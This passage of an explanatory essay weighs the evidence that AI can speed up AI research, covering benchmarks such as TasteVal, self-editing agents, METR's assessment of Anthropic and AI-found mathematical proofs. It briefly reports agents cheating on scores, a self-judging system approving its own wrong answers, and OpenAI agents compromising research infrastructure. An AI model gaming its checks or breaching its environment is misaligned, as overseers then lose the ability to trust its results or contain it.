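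One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, argues that finding a good measure is most of the work, because an AI system that aims at a poor one will learn to score well without becoming more useful, and people will then have to repair the damage. Patel replies that good learning methods tend to work far beyond the task they were invented for. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, for example, but it also turned out to be good at generating text and images. Patel also cites a study he commissioned, which found that better training data contributed more than better model designs to progress in the first stage of training between 2019 and 2026. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate it artificially, and AI could learn to do that kind of work.

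This is a good reason to expect AI to take over much of the research. It doesn't show that the research will stay easy enough, because even a system that is very good at finding improvements has fewer left to find. AI's success in mathematics is likewise evidence of AI systems' ability but little evidence about *r*, because solving a hard problem doesn't usually make the solver better at solving the next one.

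The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that automating tasks will automate the whole process. In software engineering, AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they release new versions only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much their users have gained. Narayanan expects AI to take over any work that people can describe clearly as a task, leaving people the work in between, such as deciding what the tasks should be. He also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

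Narayanan's argument applies to Tadepalli's more reassuring estimate, 3.45 for capability, which assumes that the work people still do consists of longer tasks of the same kind, which AI will be able to do as its time horizon grows. If some of that work is a different kind of activity, longer time horizons won't enable AI to do it. The human share would then stop shrinking, and research would reach a fixed limit however efficient the AI became.

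## Controlled tests of AI systems on AI research

The growth models depend on how much AI research can be done by machines, and how well. One way to find out is to give AI systems and human experts the same research problems. The results also bear on whether people are intelligent enough to build superintelligence. If people build a machine that matches them at AI research, it has the ability they used to build it. If it does the research better than they do, they have met Chalmers's condition for takeoff in the ability that matters most to the argument.

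But these tests compare a machine with one expert at a time, not with the whole company that built it.

### From RE-Bench to TasteVal

In 2024 METR gave human experts and AI systems seven research-engineering problems, such as making a training program run faster. On this test, called RE-Bench, the best AI systems scored four times as high as the people when both had two hours per problem. But people gained more from extra time. They scored slightly higher than the best AI system with eight hours, and twice as high with 32 hours spread over several attempts. Real research projects last months, so these results were a good reason to doubt that AI could take over research.

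*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested newer models on longer tasks. It aimed to measure "experimental taste", the ability to design good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them, separately from programming skill. The Researcher, either a person or the model being tested, therefore never wrote the code for an experiment. Instead, the Researcher described the experiment in words to an AI system called the Coder, which carried it out and reported the results. The Coder was always Claude Opus 4.8. Each attempt could use one H100, a graphics processor common in AI data centres, for up to 40 hours within an overall limit of 120 hours.

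The eight tasks include choosing training data, training and fine-tuning language models, and modelling human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that solutions don't appear online, but they published a similar task they had decided not to use. In it, the Researcher selects 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) from a pool about ten times that size to train a small language model. The score depends on how well the model predicts other text in nine languages, weighted equally. The pool contains over a hundred times as much Mandarin as Zulu, so the Researcher has to decide, for example, how often to repeat the Zulu.

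For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts were first paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field, and they were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt at each became the baseline.

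The main measure is a multiplier: the computing time the expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the model needs. If the expert reached their final score in 40 hours and the model reached the same score in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. A model weaker than the expert has a multiplier below 1. OpenAI's o1, for example, had a multiplier of 0.07, meaning the expert needed an estimated three hours to match what o1 achieved in 40.

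The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3. The 95 per cent interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results differed greatly between tasks. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that, though the faster trend is based on less than a year of data.

The quality of the models' final results relative to the expert's has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months since 2023 with no sign of acceleration. The newest models have therefore become much faster at reaching a given result, but have not improved as much at going beyond it.

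The comparison favors the humans in one respect, because it sets the models' typical attempt against the best human attempt. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including salary. But the experts could not use AI to plan their experiments, as most researchers now can, so the test doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 alone would beat an expert who had its help.

### What the models do with more time

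TasteVal gives some evidence that AI systems no longer run out of ideas as early as they did on RE-Bench. After the first 30 hours of computing, 43 per cent of attempts by Claude Fable 5.1 improved their result, compared with 21 per cent of attempts by GPT-5. Older models such as o1 mostly kept adjusting the settings of their first working solution. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it began to predict results and to list the conditions under which it would abandon an experiment. Its multiplier rose by an estimated 38 per cent, but the uncertainty range included no gain.

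People were still better at judging whether a result was real. If scores vary by 1 per cent from one run to the next by chance, a gain of half a per cent may be luck. The strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any smaller gain from a single run. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was due to chance.

The models also did worse without a clear score to aim at. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the data the models normally used to check their progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had not faced this harder version, so the models may have done better relative to people than these figures suggest. Both models sensibly built their own tests, but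 Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real scores poorly.

A shortage of computing power could stop a software explosion, but better taste has the same effect as more computing power. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend in taste into the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If AI directed every experiment and no money went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself over most of the range that the economists consider plausible. If a third of spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 per cent of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations because they assume that taste improves as quickly in large-scale research as it does on eight small tasks.

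### Systems that rewrite their own code

In TasteVal, the model works on a separate problem and remains the same afterwards. Other experiments come closer to recursive self-improvement because the system works on its own tools or the software it depends on.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves programs by a process similar to natural selection. A language model alters some of the best programs found so far, and an evaluator, which the user usually supplies, scores the new versions, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). The user also provides instructions and a starting program, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). AlphaEvolve's applications include data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix multiplication, which is the main calculation in a neural network, according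 to the survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025).

Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made an important matrix-multiplication routine 23 per cent faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it helped to speed up the training of successors to the models it runs on. But such a small saving does little to speed up the next round of improvements, and AlphaEvolve's own search method did not change.

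*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming agent that edits its own code. The first version was a simple agent, made up of a language model and the code that provides its tools and controls how it works. In each round, the agent examined its failures, chose a new feature and added it to its code. The researchers tested each new version on programming problems and kept every version that could still edit code, including poor ones, as a possible ancestor of later versions. They relied on these tests instead of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would need.

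After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems on one benchmark, SWE-bench, up from 20 per cent, and 30.7 per cent on another, up from 14.2 per cent. Changes to its code let it, for example, view a file a few lines at a time, and make several attempts and choose the best. The changes also helped models they were not designed for. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original code solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench problems and the rewritten code solved 59.5 per cent.

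The language model, the benchmarks and the rules for choosing ancestors all stayed fixed. When the researchers had the original agent make every change, instead of letting improved agents make them, progress soon tapered off. This suggests the improved agents were better at making improvements, at least in programming, where they were practising the same skill they needed to edit themselves.

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit its procedure for deciding what to change next. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable too and tested the system on tasks other than programming. Over 100 rounds, its accuracy at predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper rose from 0 to 71 per cent. The original agent scored 0 only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so these figures exaggerate the gain. Its score for designing rewards to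 train a simulated robot rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the score of the standard hand-written reward. The language models, the tests and the rule for choosing ancestors again stayed fixed.

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, applies the same idea to an agent that does AI research. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, had one agent rewrite another's code and kept a rewrite only if the second agent then did better on hidden tests for the same cost. In eight days the first agent proposed 99 rewrites, of which seven passed. The second agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two other runs produced only two and four successful rewrites.

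The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection, including one on weather forecasting. On a separate set of tasks, the rate of cheating, meaning getting a high score through changes that were useless in practice, fell from 55 to 32 per cent, although nobody had selected for this.

The seven successful rewrites were numbers 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. Improvement continued for most of the run, but the gaps between successes did not get shorter. There was little reason to expect them to, because the engineers' own agent proposed the rewrites and did not change during the run.

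These three systems do not change the language model, so its abilities limit what they can achieve. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) describes MetaRSI-v1, which can also update the model, its training data, and the policy that decides which kind of update to make next. With a fixed budget and no help from a stronger model, it produced a successor that scored 3.6 points higher than the one produced by the best fixed procedure.

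### Better at tasks or better at improving?

An engineer can add five points to a system's score every month without getting any better at improving it. The same can be true when a machine makes the changes, so *What Improves, Who Drives It*, the November 2026 roadmap, separates progress in the system from progress in the "improver", which is whatever proposes, tests, selects and applies changes. If only the system improves, progress may continue, but nothing makes it speed up. Good's argument depends on the improver getting better too.

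A high score alone doesn't show that this has happened. The roadmap cites work in which an agent's own performance poorly predicted how good its descendants would be. To compare two improvers fairly, researchers have to give both the same system to work on and the same budget, and see which produces the better successor.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, read 114 studies of self-improving systems, 26 of which claimed to have produced a better improver. Most of the 26 made some relevant comparison, but only four compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with equal budgets. Of the 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, only 22 per cent ran the whole process more than once and tested the results independently.

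Three of the 2026 systems have gone through tests of roughly this kind.

| Test | Earlier improver | Revised improver |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents: score after 50 rounds on a new task, with each improver frozen | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| Hyperagents: score after 200 rounds on that task, with both free to keep revising themselves | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| AIDE²: average score after 50 rounds | 0.782 | 0.780 |
| MetaRSI-v1: points gained in the second round | 4.9 | 7.2 |
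| MetaRSI-v1: total points gained over five rounds | 20.7 | 26.2 |

The first Hyperagents result is the clearest evidence of a better improver. The revised improver had practised only on paper reviews and robots, and the new task was to mark solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Zhang and her co-authors also transferred its two parts separately. The part that makes changes gave nearly the whole benefit by itself (0.62), while the part that does the tasks gave little (0.10). During its earlier practice, the improver had started recording which changes worked and what to try next, which is useful for almost any task.

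In the longer test, the original improver could also revise itself, and it nearly caught up with the revised one. The remaining difference was not statistically significant. The revised improver had a useful head start, but there was no sign that its lead kept growing. The task may have become too hard to improve on much further, which would have hidden a difference between them.

In AIDE²'s "ignition test", the researchers had the best agent from the first half of the run propose the rewrites. On average it did as well as the engineers' agent, and it seemed to reach that level in about half as many rounds. The researchers considered the result inconclusive because they had only three runs for each agent, and more would have been too expensive.

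MetaRSI-v1's revised improver stayed ahead for five rounds, though both improvers' gains shrank with each round. The comparison leaves out the resources used to revise the improver. The growth models predict shrinking gains when *r* is below 1, but the shrinking gains here don't establish that *r* is below 1. If a score has a maximum, gains must shrink near the top even if the improver keeps getting better.

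People have thus built machines that can make better improvers, at least in a few narrow settings. Chen and colleagues say that to show such gains compound, researchers would need to repeat the comparison over several generations, include the full cost, and find that the advantage grows. None of the systems in the table has passed such a test.

### Who chooses the problem

In all these experiments, people decided what to work on and how to measure success. Making these decisions can take longer than solving the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn spent about 30 hours designing and building each TasteVal task. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out how to describe their problems and score the answers so that the system would reach valid solutions. Narayanan expects this work between tasks to remain with people.

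It is hard to test whether AI can identify promising research ideas, because experts disagree about which ones are promising. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, models are shown 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and predict which one in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Before discussion, the researchers' ratings matched other researchers' choices only 53 per cent of the time, close to chance. After discussion, Anthropic dropped the less certain cases and estimated that a human researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers 77 per cent of the time. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, reached 60 per cent. The model therefore seems to be behind people here, but the benchmark measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which project would succeed.

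Automatic scoring avoids such disagreements, but the measure may still be poor. Chen and colleagues describe one system that judged its own answers and approved more and more of them, while the share that were correct stayed the same. In another experiment, changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed the task it was supposed to learn. *MetaRSI / RSI2* concludes that what a system can verify, not what it can do, limits how far it can improve itself.

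TasteVal's scores are unusually reliable, scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and each experiment fits on a single graphics processor. Leading laboratories run many experiments at once on far larger machines, and may have to wait months to find out whether an idea works at full scale. With many processors, a researcher can try more ideas at once but doesn't get more chances to learn from one result before planning the next experiment. A model's multiplier could therefore be higher or lower in a real laboratory.

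None of these tests provides much evidence about whether AI systems can find new research directions. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model search the literature and classify 540 of the solutions the AI systems submitted. Most of the weaker solutions adjusted a known method, while most of the stronger ones combined several. A few changed part of an existing method, but none contained a part that was new to the literature. About 1,600 more experiments, including failed ones, from the most successful attempts also contained nothing new.

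The experts didn't invent anything either, so this isn't clear evidence of a limit on AI. Of their solutions, 20 per cent adjusted a known method, 72 per cent combined several and 8 per cent changed part of one. People do sometimes invent new methods, so the test was probably too short, or its problems too well defined, for inventing one to be worthwhile. The test also measures only progress on the given problem, so it would have scored the transformer only as a better translation system.

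## Evidence from working laboratories and from mathematics

Throughout 2026, AI companies used their own systems on research projects that ran for months and used far more computing power than TasteVal allowed. The companies' records cover the whole research process, including the parts a short test leaves out. But no company runs a second laboratory without AI for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress AI caused. Results in mathematics are easier to judge because a computer can check a proof.

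### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of a working laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about 2.5 full-time METR employees spent 11 weeks at the company, from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

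METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate, made before the newest internal models were available, was lower. The estimate also changes with the choice of data and method.

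| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| Earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, or Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration isn't real.

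METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The 80 per cent is a share of the increase in pace, not of the research itself. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.2.

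It makes sense to treat late 2025 separately, because a new method can speed up progress even if AI did none of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April 2026, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A change like that can raise the pace once without making the next change easier to find.

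### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other AI developers go faster. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

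The redactions matter most for METR's conclusion that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. In the growth models, a bottleneck could stop a software explosion. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check it.

An example from August shows how much can depend on wording. Anthropic wrote in the public version of a report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

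Anthropic's safety policy also uses a factor of 2 as a threshold. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, though it agrees that their risk of causing a catastrophe was low.

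A laboratory that doubled its pace once and then stayed there would pass the threshold without an explosion. In the growth equation with an *r* of 1.2, software has to double ten times before its growth rate doubles once, which takes far more than a year at the rates economists have measured. The sudden rise at Anthropic therefore looks more like the effect of handing tasks to AI, which can raise the pace a lot but ends when no tasks are left to hand over. The rise is strong evidence against the claim that nothing had accelerated, but it does much less to answer Naam's claim that the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

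### Eight times as much code

Programming is the part of AI research that companies can measure most easily. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) applied some standard economic models to this figure and concluded that programming agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

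Suppose every project needs a fixed amount of programming and a fixed amount of other work. If programming took half of a researcher's time and AI made it instant, the researcher could finish twice as many projects and would produce twice as much code. For code to increase eightfold, programming must have taken at least seven-eighths of the researcher's time.

That's implausibly high, so researchers must be producing more code per project than before. The extra code may be valuable, as Kwa's models assume. But a commenter on Kwa's note suggested that people may now test more ideas and still find good ones about as often as they used to. AI may also write longer code for the same job.

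Experiments could settle this, but they are getting harder to run. METR has tried to measure AI's effect by having software developers do some tasks with AI and some without. In February 2026, it reported that developers were reluctant to include tasks they might have to do without AI. The trial may therefore be missing the tasks that AI helps with most, so it probably understates AI's effect. Asking staff how much faster they work isn't an easy substitute. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the risk, partly because the sample was small and people are poor at answering such questions accurately.

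### What people still do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August its AI agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person in the research organisation worked. Before June, the agents had worked less in total than the people.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimates how often agents completed tasks from researchers without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. The rate depended heavily on the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

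Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the success rate depends on their choices as well as on the agents' ability. It can rise because researchers have learned which tasks suit the agents, or fall if better agents encourage them to hand over harder work. The September report found that researchers were delegating longer and more complex tasks. For that report, OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether tasks had succeeded and excluded those with uncertain outcomes.

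Agents that succeed at 46 per cent of tasks are still far from doing research without people. If a project consisted of ten such tasks, and success at one didn't affect the others, agents would complete all ten without help in about one project out of 2,400. If a person took over whenever an agent failed, the project could succeed every time, but the person would have to do about half of it. Even if the agents' half took no time, the project would go only 1.85 times as fast as it would with people alone.

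Besides completing assigned tasks, people at OpenAI set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People also stepped in to help at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time and become the main bottleneck.

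Safety decisions can also delay research. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted its Astra model to a more secure environment. The number of processors assigned to Astra-class experiments fell by 59 per cent within a week, but researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, so the restriction slowed this line of research much more than it slowed the whole laboratory.

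Outside the laboratories, the boundary between human and machine work is less clear, because people no longer choose research problems entirely by themselves. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists often asked AI to propose what to investigate when they were looking for a direction, but when they were working on a specific research question, they typically supplied it themselves and asked AI to refine or evaluate it. They followed up on about a third of the AI's outputs.

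People and AI systems made all of this progress together, so it is evidence that the combination can improve AI. It doesn't show that the AI systems could continue alone, as a starting system must, or that people could have gone this fast without them. But people built these AI systems, mostly before AI could help much with the work. If people use them to build a starting system, people will have been intelligent enough, just as astronomers discovered Neptune even though they needed a telescope to see it.

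### Better methods and more computers

How far extra research could go on a fixed stock of computers depends partly on whether researchers' ideas or their computers contribute more to progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 100,000 H100 processors would take about a month to perform 10^26 operations. Kaplan adds that public estimates of the computing power used to train these models have typically been too high.

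Anyone who relied on those estimates gave computing power too much credit and algorithms too little. Correcting this makes a software explosion more plausible, because better algorithms don't require new factories.

But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true because a company uses only part of its computing power to train the models it releases, and researchers use much of the rest for experiments that lead to better algorithms. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, while the company's computing power was growing significantly. So algorithms can dominate progress even if researchers would soon stop finding better ones without more computers.

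Kaplan's post also includes Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a similar record in November and proposed that laboratories use it to help limit their pace. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on anyone's choice of benchmarks, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. It could therefore miss much of the improvement that matters for AI research. METR has a similar difficulty with its own tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

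### The Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, AI systems have done things that the best human experts had tried and failed to do. The most famous example is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It limits the error in a smooth formula that estimates how many primes there are up to a given number. The formula gives about 78,628 primes below a million, while the true number is 78,498, an error of 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error for the primes up to *x* is always less than √*x* × ln(*x*)/8π once *x* reaches 2,657. For a million, that limit is about 550. Computers had confirmed the hypothesis in trillions of cases, but there could still have been an exception beyond them.

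Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, found with the company's AI model, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way. Another post by Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes him saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

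The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step follows from the ones before. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the conjecture, but that statement is short. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Lean's community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which confirmed both this proof and the proof of a more general result that covers primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on.

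Lean also removes an obstacle in Alexander's theorem. Its checker rejects any false step, so people can rely on Claude's checked proofs without knowing that Claude believes only true things.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

The Unique Games Conjecture is about problems that are hard even to solve approximately. In a unique game, each point must take one of *k* colours, and rules link pairs of points. Under each rule, the colour of one point leaves exactly one acceptable colour for the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, an algorithm can easily find it by choosing a colour for one point, following the rules from point to point, and starting again with a different colour if two rules conflict. This takes at most *k* attempts for each connected group of points.

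This method fails if even the best colouring breaks a few rules. In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish a game in which some colouring obeys 99 per cent of the rules from one in which no colouring obeys more than 1 per cent. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Khot conjectured that this holds however close the two percentages are to 100 and 0.

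The conjecture has consequences for many practical problems, such as dividing a network into two parts so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture and a Lean version on 6 October 2026. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

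This is a clearer example of a machine's own ability than the Riemann proof, in which Alpöge chose the direction. The machines still build on human work, since they learned mathematics from what people wrote, and some projects also draw on a particular line of human research. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog, describes two announcements in September about the Navier-Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids. OpenAI announced a solution to the famous open problem about them. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster had reported progress with Alpöge on related questions, using a programme of research that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had begun. Buckmaster held back one of the results because Lean had not finished checking it.

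### How far people understand the proofs

A computer can certify a proof that no person has read. Someone reading one line of the Riemann proof every second, without sleeping, would need more than six months to finish, yet Lean's community certified it within a day. Five days after the first release, a 76,000-line version appeared. The same reader could finish that one in 21 hours. Formal code is hard to follow at that speed, but a team of mathematicians can study 76,000 lines.

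People already understand some of the other AI proofs well. In November a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much quantum computers can gain on certain problems. The system ran on an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) simplified and strengthened a proof by another internal Anthropic model, which they could hardly have done without understanding it.

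So people can sometimes follow an argument they did not find. This helps ease the worry that if machines designed better machines, their human makers would lose track at the first step. But a proof is easier to follow than a trained neural network, because every step in a proof has a reason that someone can look up.

Many mathematicians think the goal of mathematics is understanding. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for understanding. Their objection is about what is good for mathematics, so it isn't evidence against AI's ability.

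### Can success in mathematics carry over to AI research?

These proofs show that people can build systems that surpass their makers, and even the best human experts, in a field that demands years of training and original ideas. Nobody told the AI system what construction would prove the Unique Games Conjecture, so the key idea didn't come from its makers.

Mathematics suits machines well because a system can try thousands of arguments and a checker can reject the wrong ones with little effort. AI research has no check that is both as easy to run and as reliable.

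Automatic checking can't be the whole explanation, though. OpenAI's agents did badly at writing the code that runs its models, even though people can test whether such code works and how fast it is. They did much better at monitoring training runs. Machines will probably improve quickly in fields where they can check their answers, but they aren't always good at those fields already.

A proof can also be famous without making the next AI system any better. The work by Alman and Vassilevska Williams is about algorithms, so it is closer to AI than the Riemann hypothesis is. One of its results is a faster way to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. This had seemed to take roughly *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and the new exponent is 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, that saves about 1 per cent of the steps, even if the new method adds no overhead. The proof refuted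 a standard assumption in the field, but it won't make training models any faster.

### Where the laboratories and the controlled tests disagree

AI does best when the goal is clear, in both the controlled tests and the laboratory records. METR's finding covers only well-specified tasks, and on TasteVal the models did worse when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method. RE-Bench found in 2024 that people had an advantage on long problems. Similarly, people in the laboratories still have to step in during many of the longer tasks.

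The two kinds of evidence conflict on originality. None of the 540 AI solutions to TasteVal tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a part that was new to the literature. But in mathematics, AI produced at least one completely new construction within a few months in 2026. TasteVal's short, well-defined tasks therefore explain the lack of new methods in its solutions better than a general inability to invent does.

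They also seem to conflict on speed. The leading models' multiplier on TasteVal doubled about every three months after December 2025, which would be an eightfold rise in nine months. Anthropic's pace of progress only about doubled in a year. One explanation is that good experimental design doesn't relieve other constraints, such as the number of processors or the length of a training run. Another is that a model with worse judgement than a company's own researchers adds little to their choice of experiments, however fast it is improving. The leading models passed the experts on TasteVal only in 2026, so most of the effect on the laboratories may not have appeared when METR finished its work in October.

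## Surveys, interviews and forecasts

AI researchers can weigh the controlled tests and the laboratory records together, and those at the leading companies have seen unpublished results. Their opinions are therefore some evidence, though weaker evidence than the results themselves would be. But most surveys are about when machines will match people or what will happen after that, and hardly any cover whether people are intelligent enough to build such machines.

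The organisers of a poll at a Dartmouth College conference in 2006 came close to asking whether humans are intelligent enough to build superintelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) includes some of the results. The organisers asked when people would understand the basic operations of the brain well enough to simulate human thought on a machine, and 19 of the 89 who answered chose "never". They also asked when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and 50 of 123 chose "never". Doubts about machines therefore seem to have been more common than doubts about whether people could understand the brain. Someone who doubted that people would understand the brain could still expect them to build AI without that understanding, as developers have since been doing.

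### What people expect after human-level AI

In a survey run in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that machines would at some point be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents then estimated how likely it was that, within two years of that point and within 30 years, there would be "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions".

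| Group | Replies | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

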